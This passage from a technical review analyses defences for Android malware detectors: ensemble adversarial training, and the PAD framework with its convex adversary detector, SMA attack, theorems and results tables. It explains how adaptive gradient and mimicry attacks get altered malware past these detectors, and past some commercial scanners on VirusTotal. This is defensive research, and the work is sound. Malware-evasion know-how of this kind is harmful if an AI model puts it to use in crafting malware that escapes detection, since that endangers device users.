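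The evidence in the malware study is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because Li and Li do not report how well any individual member withstood an attack. They infer from the ensemble's results that its members were robust against short attacks and vulnerable to long ones. But if the ensemble's success is the only evidence that its members are robust, no result could contradict the study's conclusion.

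AT-MA might stand in for the missing figures, since it has the same design as a single member and was trained on the same mixture. Under iMaxMA, it was much more robust on Drebin than on Androzoo. If the claim were right, an ensemble should then have helped more on Drebin, but it hurt there and helped on Androzoo. This does not refute the claim either, because networks hardened together can be much weaker individually than a network hardened alone, as in the experiment of Grefenstette and colleagues.

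A proper test would measure each member's accuracy under the same attacks as the ensemble's. Li and Li could also have compared ADE-MA with five separately trained AT-MA networks and with a single network five times the size, the two controls that Grefenstette and colleagues used for their pair. Without these controls, readers cannot tell whether the gains on Androzoo come from combining networks or from having more parameters. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, later tested eight detectors, including AT-MA, but neither of the ensembles.

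### More false alarms than the single network

The ensembles did not reduce the false alarms that AT-MA had introduced. The figures below are for unattacked apps.

| Defence | Drebin: benign apps flagged (%) | Drebin: malware missed (%) | Drebin: F1 (%) | Androzoo: benign apps flagged (%) | Androzoo: malware missed (%) | Androzoo: F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.32 | 3.72 | 96.93 | 0.48 | 2.74 | 97.26 |
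| AT-MA | 3.66 | 1.59 | 87.18 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 93.60 |
| ADE-MA | 4.96 | 1.59 | 83.61 | 4.32 | 1.45 | 88.28 |
| dADE-MA | 3.69 | 1.95 | 86.94 | 3.65 | 1.57 | 89.77 |

ADE-MA raised 1,300 more false alarms than AT-MA per 100,000 benign apps on Drebin and 2,190 more on Androzoo, without catching more unaltered malware. Its F1 on Androzoo was about 5 points lower than AT-MA's and 9 points lower than the undefended network's. Li and Li suspect that the ensembles concentrate on altered examples that lie far from ordinary programs. As with AT-MA, the extra false alarms may explain part of the ensembles' lead on Androzoo.

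To find out what dADE-MA relied on, Li and Li ranked the Drebin features by their effect on its accuracy. They made a first selection with a random forest trained to imitate the ensemble, so the ranking is approximate. Of the top 20 features, 18 mainly helped to recognize benign apps, and the fifth was a component of an advertising library, which has little to do with whether an app is harmful. Li and Li conclude that a hardened detector gains robustness by relying on less informative features, but loses some accuracy when there is no attack. Even so, iMaxMA with GDKDE often altered eight of the 20, so the ensemble still relied on features that attackers can change.

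### Commercial scanners and apps that no longer ran

Li and Li also tested whether their attack would affect commercial antivirus products. They used iMaxMA with GDKDE to alter 800 malicious Drebin apps to evade dADE-MA, then submitted the original and altered versions to VirusTotal, which ran more than 70 scanners. About 99% of the original apps were flagged by at least 24 scanners. Most of the altered apps were flagged by fewer than 25, but none got past every scanner.

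The effect varied widely among the eight well-known products that Li and Li examined separately. The changes hardly affected Kaspersky, ESET-NOD32 and F-Secure, while McAfee, Comodo and Symantec missed many more of the altered apps. The attack had not used any of these products, so changes prepared against a research model can also work against commercial software. But it is uncertain how much of the drop in detection comes from the attack itself. Li and Li had to take each app apart and rebuild it, which could by itself defeat a scanner that looks for known files, and they did not submit rebuilt apps without the adversarial changes for comparison.

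The emulator check casts further doubt on the result, because only three of the eight usable apps still ran after the changes. A scanner that passes a broken app has not let working malware through. Li and Li did not check whether the apps that evaded the most scanners still ran.

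## Principled Adversarial Malware Detection: the method and its guarantees

AT-MA and both ensembles did worse under iMaxMA than under the attack they had trained on, probably because the search in training can stop at a low peak of the loss. Adding more attacks or networks does not fix this. In *PAD* (2023), Li and colleagues try to remove the problem by adding an adversary detector, a second model that flags inputs that look manipulated. They choose this model's mathematical form so that the attacker's problem can have a single peak, which a simple search can reach. They call the framework Principled Adversarial Malware Detection (PAD) and the detector they trained with it PAD-SMA.

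### Two models and three answers

The malware detector classifies a vector $x$ as malicious or benign, as before. The adversary detector gives the same vector a score, $\psi(x)$, which should be high if someone has manipulated the program. The final answer depends on whether the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

| Malware detector | Score up to $\tau$ | Score above $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | malicious | malicious |
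| Benign | benign | not sure |

"Not sure" means that the program needs further analysis. The second model's score never clears a program that the malware detector has flagged. To get malware accepted as benign, an attacker has to fool the malware detector and also keep the score at or below $\tau$.

Some ordinary programs exceed the threshold too. Li and colleagues set $\tau$ in their main tests so that 5% of the programs in a validation set were above it. If an app store used this setting on 100,000 new apps, up to 5,000 of them could be labeled "not sure".

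### Training both models together

PAD extends the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training. $F$ is again the loss of the malware detector, with the parameters $\theta$. The adversary detector has its own loss $G$ and its own parameters $\vartheta$. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[F(\theta,x,y)+G(\vartheta,x)+\beta_1F(\theta,x',1)+\beta_2G(\vartheta,x')\Big].$$

The first two terms cover the original programs, and the other two cover the attacked malware $x'$. The malware detector should label $x'$ malicious, and the adversary detector should give it a high score. Li and colleagues set $\beta_2$ to 1. They set $\beta_1$ to 0.1 on the Drebin data and to 0.01 on Malscan, a collection of 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign Android apps from 2011 to 2018.

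The attack in the inner maximization has to deal with both models. It searches the box for the vector that maximizes

$$J(x')=F(\theta,x',1)-\lambda\,\psi_\vartheta(x').$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack penalizes a high adversary score. Suppose one altered version of an app has a detector loss of 1.2 and an adversary score of 0.9, and another has a loss of 0.8 and a score of 0.1. With $\lambda=0$, the attack selects the first version. With $\lambda=1$, the values of $J$ are 0.3 and 0.7, so it selects the second. Li and colleagues tried the seven powers of ten from 0.001 to 1,000 in preliminary experiments and chose $\lambda=1$.

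The adversary detector also needs examples of manipulation that don't depend on the attack. For these, Li and colleagues use salt-and-pepper noise, which picks at least half of a vector's entries at random and sets each to its maximum. A vector with 10,000 entries then has at least 5,000 ones. The loss $G$ is $-\log(1-\psi(x))$ for an original vector and $-\log\psi(x)$ for a manipulated one. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus signs, without which training would reward wrong answers.)

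This noise is crude because few real apps contain half of all the features. A model can learn to spot it without learning to spot an attack that adds three permissions, so the subtler examples have to come from $x'$. Li and colleagues train the adversary detector on attacked vectors with fractional entries. Because they treat these vectors as anomalies, they can drop the requirement of zeros and ones during the search. However, the detector might learn to recognize the fractions themselves, which never appear in the vector of a real program.

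### A network that is convex in its input

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A bowl has this shape. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, showed that constraints on a network's parameters can make its output a convex function of its input. Each layer computes

$$z_{k+1}=\sigma\big(W_kz_k+S_kx+b_k\big),$$

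where $z_k$ is the output of the previous layer, $x$ the original input, $b_k$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the activation function, which the network applies to every neuron. The weights $S_k$ connect each layer directly to the input. The first layer has no previous layer and uses only $S_0x+b_0$.

*Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) explains that the output is convex if the weights $W_k$ are non-negative and the activation function $\sigma$ is convex and never decreases. The first layer applies $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of the inputs, which gives a convex function of the inputs. The second layer takes a weighted sum of such functions, which is also convex because no weight is negative. A negative weight would turn a convex function upside down. The direct connections $S_kx$ may have negative weights because they are linear in the input, and adding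 a linear term preserves convexity. Applying $\sigma$ again also preserves convexity, and the same reasoning covers all later layers.

PAD also requires both networks to be smooth, meaning that their gradients must not jump. The gradient of the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, jumps at zero. Li and colleagues replaced ReLU with ELU, which returns $e^v-1$ for a negative value $v$ and leaves positive values unchanged. This form of ELU is convex and never decreases, so it also suits the adversary detector. The change slightly reduced the malware detector's accuracy.

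Only one of the two models is convex, and only in its input. The malware detector is an ordinary network. Neither model's loss is convex in the parameters, so the outer minimization is as hard as for any other neural network.

### SMA, the stepwise mixture of attacks

MaxMA runs each attack to its end before it compares the results. SMA compares three forms of PGD at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of $J$ at the current vector.
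2. Derive an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ move from this gradient, and project each result back into the box.
3. Round the three results to zeros and ones, and compute $J$ for each rounded vector.
4. Continue from the unrounded result whose rounded version has the highest $J$.

The following example uses invented values of $J$. The three middle columns give the value after each move and rounding.

| Step | $J$ at the start | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Kept |
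|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | ℓ1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | ℓ2 (tie) |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.40 | ℓ2 |

In the first step, the ℓ1 move adds a whole feature, while rounding undoes the other two moves. In the second step, no single feature change helps. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ moves tie, and the search here continues with ℓ2. Its fractional changes stay in the vector, and in the third step they grow large enough for rounding to change two features at once. A pure ℓ1 search would not have found this pair. The second step also started from a vector that a pure ℓ2 search would not have reached.

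SMA chooses a move at each step, as the image method of Maini and colleagues does, but its three moves all search the same box. The moves also start from the same vector, so they can all use one gradient, whereas MaxMA needs a separate gradient for every step of every attack.

However, the rounding in step 3 may reduce the variety of moves. At 0.02 per entry, a change needs about 25 ℓ∞ moves to survive rounding. Until then, the ℓ∞ result can only tie with the current vector, and any ℓ1 move that raises $J$ beats it. The mixture might therefore consist mostly of ℓ1 moves. Li and colleagues introduced the rounding because it improved robustness in early experiments, but they do not report how often SMA chose each move.

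When SMA is used to attack finished detectors, it has three additional steps. It groups features that depend on one another and adds up their gradients to decide whether to change the whole group. It then rounds the final vector and maps the changes back to a program.

### How a convex score can leave a single peak

A concave function is shaped like an upside-down bowl. Any local peak is also its highest point, so a search that keeps climbing cannot get stuck at a lower peak. The detector's loss $F$ is not concave, but subtracting the convex function $\lambda\psi$ adds downward curvature everywhere. If the added curvature is strong enough, $F-\lambda\psi$ is concave.

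A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the loss be $\sin x$ and the adversary score $x^2/2$. The second derivative of the difference is

$$\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\Big(\sin x-\lambda\frac{x^2}{2}\Big)=-\sin x-\lambda .$$

The term $-\sin x$ is at most 1, so the second derivative is negative everywhere once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. The table shows the peaks for $x$ between 0 and 10.

| $\lambda$ | Peaks of the difference at | Loss $\sin x$ at the highest peak |
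|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 and 7.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 and 7.07 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, a search that starts at 8 climbs to the peak at 7.07 and misses the far higher one at 1.43. With $\lambda=2$, every search ends at 0.45, but the detector's loss there is less than half of its maximum. A higher $\lambda$ makes the attacker's problem easier to solve by changing the goal, giving more weight to looking normal and less to fooling the malware detector. If a developer raised $\lambda$ far enough, the problem could be solved exactly, but the resulting attacks would be harmless.

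For networks with many inputs, the condition involves two constants. $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the input changes:

$$\|\nabla_xF(x)-\nabla_xF(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

$M$ is the corresponding lower limit for the adversary score, whose gradient must change by at least $M\,\|x-x'\|_2$. A convex function with a positive $M$ is called strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount in every direction. Li and colleagues prove that $J$ is strongly concave if $\lambda M>L$. In the one-dimensional example, $L$ and $M$ are both 1, so the condition is again $\lambda>1$.

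The inner maximization is concave if $\lambda$ is large enough. If $\lambda$ is too small, the problem still has many local maxima, as in earlier adversarial training. According to the paper, a hardened malware detector should have a smaller $L$, so a lower $\lambda$ is enough. However, someone attacking the finished system can choose a different $\lambda$, and with a low one the problem may again have many local maxima.

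### The bound on the inner search

The first theorem in *PAD* limits how far SMA can remain from the best attack. Let $x$ be the original vector, $x^*$ the vector with the highest $J$ in the box, and $x'$ the vector that SMA reaches after $T$ steps. If $\lambda M>L$, then

$$\frac{J(x^*)-J(x')}{J(x^*)-J(x)}\;\le\;\exp\Big(-\frac{T}{d}\cdot\frac{\lambda M-L}{\lambda L'+L}\Big).$$

The left side is the share of the possible gain that SMA has not achieved. It is 1 if SMA has gained nothing and 0 if it has found the best attack. On the right, $d$ is the number of features, and $L'$ limits how fast the gradient of the adversary score changes, as $L$ does for the loss. Since $M$ cannot be larger than $L'$, the fraction containing $\lambda$ is always below 1.

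The proof shows that each step closes a share of the remaining gap at least as large as this fraction divided by $d$. An ℓ1 move changes only one entry, and the division by $d$ accounts for the worst case, in which the gradient is equally large in every entry. With 10,000 entries, one entry then contributes only a ten-thousandth of the gradient's squared length.

With realistic numbers, the bound guarantees very little. The following calculation is not in the paper. The detectors have 10,000 features, and 0.5 is a generous assumption for the fraction. Li and colleagues do not state $T$ for training PAD-SMA in the paper or in *Principled Adversarial Malware Detection*, the introduction to their published code. They used 50 steps per attack to train their version of AT-MA and 100 steps to test detectors with SMA.

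| Steps $T$ | Fraction | Share of the gain that the search may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 99.75% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| 50 | 1 (upper limit) | 99.5% |
| 46,000 | 0.5 | 10% |

After 50 steps, the theorem guarantees SMA only 0.25% of the largest possible increase in $J$. If SMA raises $J$ by 0.1, the theorem still allows the best attack to raise it by about 40, although a loss above 0.69 is enough to fool the malware detector. It would take about 46,000 steps to guarantee that the gap between SMA and the best attack shrinks to a tenth of its initial size.

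SMA may still search well, because the bound describes the worst case. The gradient of a real detector is probably much larger for some features than for others, so a few ℓ1 moves may achieve most of the gain, although the theorem provides no evidence of this.

The proof also differs from the algorithm in assuming a step size that shrinks as the gradient shrinks, while PAD-SMA uses fixed step sizes such as 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.02 for ℓ∞. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed value does not always hold and say that other step sizes would lead to similar but less elegant results. The proof also assumes that every step stays inside the box, although projection cuts many steps short.

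### Is the adversary score strongly convex?

The theorem applies only if $\lambda M>L$, which requires a positive $M$. Li and colleagues report neither $M$ nor $L$, and they chose $\lambda=1$ by experiment. There are several reasons to doubt that the condition holds.

One concerns the activation function. Besides ELU, Li and colleagues name the sigmoid as a possible choice. This S-shaped function maps any number to one between 0 and 1, bending upwards for negative values and downwards for positive ones, so a network that uses it is generally not convex. Even a network with ELU in its hidden layers may lose convexity at the output, because the loss $G$ contains $\log\psi$ and $\log(1-\psi)$ and therefore needs scores between 0 and 1, which usually come from a sigmoid. Li and colleagues could have kept the score convex by giving the attack the raw output and applying the sigmoid only in the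 loss, but they do not specify this.

ELU is also linear for positive values, so it is not strictly convex. The proof of strict convexity in *Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2022) requires a strictly convex activation function, and strong convexity is an even stricter condition.

The size of the network is a more basic obstacle, which the paper does not discuss. The adversary detector has 10,000 inputs but only two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. The input enters through 401 weighted sums, with 200 in the first hidden layer, 200 in the second and one at the output. Two vectors that agree on all 401 sums get the same score. The input can therefore change in at least 9,599 independent directions without changing the score. The score has no curvature in these directions, so $M$ is zero and no $\lambda$ can satisfy $\lambda M>L$.

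Suppose, for example, an adversary detector has three inputs and computes $\psi=(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2$. This function is convex, but its value does not change if $x_1$ rises by 0.3 and $x_2$ falls by 0.3. If the malware detector's loss has two peaks along this direction, $F-\lambda\psi$ has the same two peaks for every $\lambda$.

The malware detector also has 200 neurons in its first layer, so its loss depends on only 200 weighted sums of its inputs. $F-\lambda\psi$ could still be concave, though not strongly concave, if the adversary score curved upwards enough in every direction in which the loss does, but the training objective doesn't ensure this.

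A simple remedy is to add a small multiple of $\|x\|_2^2$ to the network's output. *Optimizing Functionals on the Space of Probabilities with Input Convex Neural Networks* (2021) mentions that this makes such a network strongly convex. Li and colleagues describe no such term. For a vector of zeros and ones, $\|x\|_2^2$ is the number of features present, so the added term would make apps with more features look more suspicious.

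### What the measured curvature shows

Li and colleagues also tested concavity empirically. They drew 100 programs at random from each of the two test sets and computed the Hessian (the matrix of all second derivatives with respect to the input) of $F-\lambda\psi$ at each program, with $\lambda=1$. Its 10,000 eigenvalues give the curvature in 10,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a concave function has no positive eigenvalue at any point. The researchers sorted each program's eigenvalues and averaged them by rank across programs. For comparison, they did the same with an undefended network, which has no adversary score.

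Most eigenvalues were close to zero, but PAD-SMA also had some large negative ones, whereas the undefended network had relatively small positive ones. Li and colleagues conclude that PAD-SMA can make the inner maximization concave. On Malscan, however, some of PAD-SMA's eigenvalues were still positive. In the journal version, Li and colleagues concede that the detector may be robust there in the same way as earlier adversarially trained detectors, without formal guarantees.

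The measurement suggests that the adversary score bends the surface downwards, but it is weaker evidence for concavity, even on Drebin. Averaging across programs can mask a positive eigenvalue in one program with negative ones in others. The researchers also measured the curvature only at the programs themselves, while the theorem requires concavity everywhere in the box, including where an attack ends up. If the 100 Drebin programs were drawn without regard to their labels, only about 12 of them were malicious, although the attack alters only malware.

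The many eigenvalues near zero are expected in networks with so few neurons, but they also weaken the bound. The numerator $\lambda M-L$ cannot exceed the weakest downward curvature in any direction, and the denominator $\lambda L'+L$ is at least the strongest. If the weakest were 0.1 and the strongest 500, the fraction would be at most 0.0002 instead of 0.5, and cutting the gap to a tenth would take more than 100 million steps.

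### The bound on the outer minimization

The second theorem concerns the parameters of the malware detector. Let $H(\theta)$ be the average loss on the training set when every malicious program is replaced by its best attacked version. After $N$ updates of the parameters,

$$\frac1N\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla H(\theta^{(j)})\big\|\;\le\;\zeta\sqrt{\frac{8\Delta K}{N}}+2\hat c .$$

The left side is the average length of the gradient during training. On the right, $\Delta$ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, $\zeta$ measures the noise from computing each update on a small batch of programs, and $K$ limits how fast the gradient of $H$ changes. The first term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so four times as many updates halve it. The second term, $\hat c$, does not depend on $N$, so longer training does not reduce it.

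This constant error comes from the imperfect inner search. With $L_{\theta x}$ for the rate at which the gradient with respect to the parameters changes with the input, it is

$$\hat c=\big(J(x^*)-J(x)\big)\,\frac{2L_{\theta x}}{\lambda M-L}\,\exp\Big(-\frac Td\cdot\frac{\lambda M-L}{\lambda L'+L}\Big).$$

The exponential is the same as in the first theorem, and it lowers the error by only 0.25% at 50 steps and a fraction of 0.5. The error also grows without limit as $\lambda M$ approaches $L$, so the bound is not useful when the problem is barely concave.

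The appendix proves a weaker result than the theorem states, because the proof bounds the average of the gradient's squared length. If the squared length shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, the length shrinks only like $1/\sqrt[4]{N}$, so halving the length takes 16 times as many updates.

### Why convergence does not certify detection

When the gradient is zero, the parameters are at a stationary point, where small changes do not noticeably lower the loss, but the loss can still be high. For example, a malware detector whose weights are all zero and whose output equals the share of malicious examples in its training data gives every app the same probability. Its gradient is zero, yet it classifies every app as benign if malicious examples make up less than half of the training data. Real training rarely ends at this point, but the theorem does not exclude it.

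A certificate would be a statement about one particular program, namely that no permitted change to it evades detection. PAD's objective could in principle yield one. If an altered vector $x'$ escapes the adversary detector, then $\psi(x')\le\tau$, and therefore

$$F(x')\;\le\;F(x')-\lambda\psi(x')+\lambda\tau\;\le\;\max J+\lambda\tau .$$

Suppose $\lambda=1$, $\tau=0.3$ and the true maximum of $J$ for some malicious app is 0.2. Every version that escapes the adversary detector then has a loss of at most 0.5, so the malware detector gives it a probability of at least about 61% of being malicious. No attack within the box could succeed against this app. But this argument requires the true maximum or a reliable upper limit on it. SMA gives only a lower limit, the value its attack reached, and the first theorem is far too loose to derive a useful upper limit from that value.

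Li and colleagues describe PAD's robustness as provable and argue that the trained detector can withstand attacks less effective than SMA, the search used in training. That is plausible for the training programs, because the detector has already been trained on versions of them with a higher $J$ than those weaker attacks reach. The argument does not cover attacks that reach a higher $J$ than SMA.

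### From altered vectors to real programs

All of this takes place in the feature space. Li and colleagues argue that the robustness carries over to real programs because real attackers have fewer options. They picture the features as points in a network, with an arrow wherever changing one feature forces a change to another. These dependencies rule out part of the box, so the best vector $\tilde x^*$ that respects them cannot have a higher $J$ than the best vector $x^*$ in the whole box:

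$$J(\tilde x^*)\le J(x^*).$$

A detector that withstands $x^*$ should therefore also withstand $\tilde x^*$. Training can ignore the dependencies and never has to build a program, which saves time. This may lower accuracy, because the detector also learns to resist vectors that no attacker could produce. The reasoning resembles the first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues, and it likewise assumes that the box covers everything an attacker can do. Li and colleagues made this assumption more realistic by leaving out features that are easy to rename or hide, such as component names and network addresses.

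The argument also assumes that training uses the optimal attack $x^*$. In the journal version, Li and colleagues note that $x^*$ is typically hard to compute, so training uses a weaker vector $x'$. A program built from $x'$ has side-effect features that $x'$ lacks, and it may reach a higher $J$ than $x'$. Such a program could therefore still evade a detector that resists $x'$.

Even the optimal attack would not be enough, because a vector with a higher $J$ is not always better at evasion. The following invented example uses $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

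| Vector | Loss $F$ | Score $\psi$ | $J$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the box | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | malicious |
| Vector of a real program | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | benign |

The vector with the highest $J$ in the box has a low adversary score, but its loss is below 0.69, so the malware detector catches it. The real program has a lower $J$ because its adversary score is higher, but that score is still under the threshold, and its loss is high enough that the malware detector misses it. A detector can therefore withstand the vector with the highest $J$ and still accept this program as benign.

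## Principled Adversarial Malware Detection: the experimental results

PAD's theorems guarantee little about how much malware the finished detector catches, so the case for PAD-SMA depends on its test results. Li and colleagues compared it with seven other detectors on apps from the Drebin and Malscan datasets. PAD-SMA withstood repeated gradient attacks far better than AT-MaxMA (the 2023 name for AT-MA), but it did hardly any better against an attacker who imitated benign apps.

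### The eight detectors and their attackers

All eight malware detectors are neural networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. An undefended network, AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA have no adversary detector. The other five systems add a way to recognize manipulated apps:

| System | How it recognizes manipulated apps |
|---|---|
| KDE | Kernel density estimation on the activations (neuron outputs) in the undefended network's last hidden layer. Activations far from those of normal apps count as suspicious. |
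| DLA | A second network reads the activations of all layers. It learns from malware that MaxMA altered to fool the undefended network. |
| DNN⁺ | The malware detector gets a third class for manipulated apps and learns it from the same kind of altered malware. |
| ICNN | The convex network from PAD, trained only on salt-and-pepper noise, next to the undefended network. |
| PAD-SMA | The same kind of convex network, trained together with the malware detector against SMA. |

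Li and colleagues used the 5% threshold for every adversary detector and counted a "not sure" answer as a success for the defender.

An oblivious attacker tries to evade only the malware detector, while an adaptive attacker also tries to evade the adversarial-input detector. In adaptive gradient attacks, the attacker maximizes $F-\lambda\psi$, trying values of $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 100,000 in powers of ten for each app. The adaptive mimicry attacker has no gradients but can query both models. These attacks changed the feature vectors of 1,100 malicious apps from Drebin and 3,100 from Malscan. In a third set of tests, the researchers rebuilt actual apps.

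Two numbers in the paper are inconsistent with others it reports. A fifth of Malscan's 11,583 malicious apps would be about 2,317, not 3,100. The adaptive ℓ2 attack's stated step size of 0.002 limits the total change over 200 steps to 0.4, which rounding would always undo. Yet the attack got more than 96% of the Drebin malware past the undefended network, so the stated step size is probably a misprint.

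The 2023 version of AT-MaxMA also differs from the 2020 version. It trained on three forms of PGD with 50 steps each, instead of four forms with 350 steps in total. The attacked samples had a weight of 0.01 in the loss, whereas in 2020 they counted as much as the unmodified samples. Since the features changed as well, the new results don't measure progress since 2020.

### The cost without an attack

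PAD-SMA misses less ordinary malware than the undefended network but flags more benign apps. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Drebin: benign flagged | Drebin: malware missed | Drebin: accuracy | Drebin: F1 | Malscan: benign flagged | Malscan: malware missed | Malscan: accuracy | Malscan: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.45 | 3.64 | 99.18 | 96.45 | 2.73 | 1.87 | 97.70 | 97.73 |
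| AT-rFGSM | 3.43 | 2.36 | 96.69 | 87.18 | 5.49 | 0.84 | 96.86 | 96.96 |
| AT-MaxMA | 3.11 | 1.73 | 97.05 | 88.46 | 8.84 | 0.39 | 95.43 | 95.65 |
| PAD-SMA | 2.36 | 2.45 | 97.63 | 90.43 | 8.58 | 0.42 | 95.54 | 95.75 |

On Malscan, PAD-SMA lowers accuracy from 97.70% to 95.54% and raises the false-positive rate from 2.73% to 8.58%. The drop in accuracy looks small because about half of the test apps are malicious, and PAD-SMA catches more of those. At the same rates, in an app store with 100,000 benign apps and 1,000 malicious ones, PAD-SMA would raise 5,850 more false alarms than the undefended network and catch about 15 more malicious apps. Only about one in ten of the apps it flagged would be malicious, compared with one in four for the undefended network. On Drebin, the false alarms lower F1 from 96.45% to 90.43%.

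AT-MaxMA flagged slightly more benign apps than PAD-SMA in both collections, so PAD-SMA's lead under attack does not come from its malware detector flagging more apps of every kind.

Another drawback is that the adversary detector answers "not sure" for some apps. To study its behaviour, Li and colleagues set aside every test app it scored above the threshold and evaluated the malware detector on the rest, expecting the results to improve. On Drebin, accuracy rose slightly, but F1 fell to 88.61% at the 5% threshold and to 79.54% at a 10% threshold. They attribute this to joint training, which they say taught the adversary detector to score ordinary malware higher than benign apps, so the apps it removes are largely malware.

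The published accuracy and F1 values allow a rough estimate of how strong this effect is. If the threshold rejects the same share of the test set as of the validation set, about a third of the Drebin malware exceeds it at the 5% setting, but only 1% to 2% of benign apps do. The adversary detector thus works partly as a second malware detector. In normal use it changes fewer labels than the 5% suggests, because malware that the first model already flags keeps the label "malicious".

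PAD-SMA took the longest of the eight to train because it runs several attacks on each app and updates two models. Classifying a new app on one processor core takes an average of 1.72 seconds for Drebin and 8.91 seconds for Malscan. The networks run very fast, so extracting the features presumably takes most of that time.

### Adversary detectors trained without adaptive attacks

The four other adversary detectors perform well only when the attacker does not take them into account. The table gives the percentage of attacked Drebin malware that each system caught.

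| Attack | KDE | DLA | DNN⁺ | ICNN | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMA, oblivious | 96.46 | 96.82 | 29.64 | 96.64 | 97.64 |
| MaxMA, adaptive | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 89.09 |
| iMaxMA, adaptive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 88.73 |
| SMA, oblivious | 32.09 | 27.82 | 31.18 | 32.36 | 94.27 |
| SMA, adaptive | 16.36 | 0.00 | 8.64 | 0.00 | 94.46 |

Oblivious MaxMA raises the malware detector's loss as far as it can, which changes many features. KDE, DLA and ICNN detect these large changes. SMA stops as soon as the malware detector misclassifies the malware, so it makes smaller changes, and most of the altered malware evades detection even though the attacker knows nothing about the second model. DLA and DNN⁺ were trained on heavily altered malware, and ICNN on noise that changes half of a vector, so their training included no small changes.

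An adaptive attacker defeats these systems almost completely. Under iMaxMA, they caught none of the malware in Drebin and at most 0.94% of it in Malscan. A few attacks failed against some of the systems. ICNN, for example, caught 96.64% of the Drebin malware under the ℓ∞ form of PGD, but an attacker would choose an attack that works.

ICNN's failure matters most for judging PAD, because ICNN has the same kind of convex adversary detector as PAD-SMA. A convex score evidently gives no protection if neither the malware detector nor the adversary detector was trained against attacks that target both together. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) takes a similar approach with images. It adversarially trains the adversary detector in a game where the attacker alters the image and the defender adjusts the detector.

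### PAD-SMA against AT-MaxMA

The next table compares the three adversarially trained systems under adaptive attacks, again by the percentage of malware caught. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA have no second model, so an ordinary white-box attack on them is already adaptive.

| Attack | Drebin: AT-rFGSM | Drebin: AT-MaxMA | Drebin: PAD-SMA | Malscan: AT-rFGSM | Malscan: AT-MaxMA | Malscan: PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
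| Grosse | 48.00 | 87.64 | 90.91 | 9.13 | 77.26 | 85.26 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 44.46 | 80.91 | 89.72 | 6.00 | 71.68 | 84.87 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 89.73 | 96.27 | 97.18 | 63.94 | 81.55 | 95.90 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 96.55 | 98.09 | 97.46 | 99.16 | 99.52 | 99.45 |
| MaxMA | 44.36 | 80.64 | 89.09 | 5.74 | 61.77 | 85.26 |
| iMaxMA | 43.36 | 69.64 | 88.73 | 1.65 | 47.07 | 83.45 |
| SMA | 57.82 | 84.09 | 94.46 | 28.77 | 78.36 | 97.48 |
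| Mimicry ×1 | 88.91 | 90.27 | 94.18 | 75.39 | 82.48 | 83.68 |
| Mimicry ×10 | 71.82 | 74.27 | 81.18 | 49.13 | 60.71 | 59.94 |
| Mimicry ×30 | 66.45 | 70.64 | 74.27 | 39.94 | 52.48 | 53.68 |

PAD-SMA's clearest success is against iMaxMA, where it caught 88.73% of the Drebin malware and 83.45% of the Malscan malware, compared with 69.64% and 47.07% for AT-MaxMA. (The paper's text gives 69.94% for AT-MaxMA on Drebin, but only 69.64% corresponds to a whole number of the 1,100 apps.) Repeating MaxMA five times lowered AT-MaxMA's detection rate by 11.0 points on Drebin and 14.7 on Malscan, but lowered PAD-SMA's by only 0.4 and 1.8 points. Li and colleagues credit this to PAD's convergence guarantees, although the guarantee for the inner search is nearly vacuous at realistic numbers of steps.

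PAD-SMA's lead over AT-MaxMA nearly disappears under mimicry with 30 benign models. On Drebin, PAD-SMA caught 74.27% of the malware and AT-MaxMA caught 70.64%. On Malscan, they caught 53.68% and 52.48%, a difference of 37 apps out of 3,100. With ten models, AT-MaxMA was ahead on Malscan by 24 apps. The researchers tested only one trained system of each kind, so differences this small may well be due to chance. But with 30 models, each detector clearly missed nearly half of the Malscan malware.

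The adversary detector may share the malware detector's weakness here. It has learned to give malware higher scores than benign apps, so malware that resembles a benign app can both get a lower score from it and fool the malware detector. Under oblivious mimicry ×30, PAD-SMA caught 81.27% on Drebin and 65.45% on Malscan, so attackers who could also query the adversary detector gained another 7 and 12 points.

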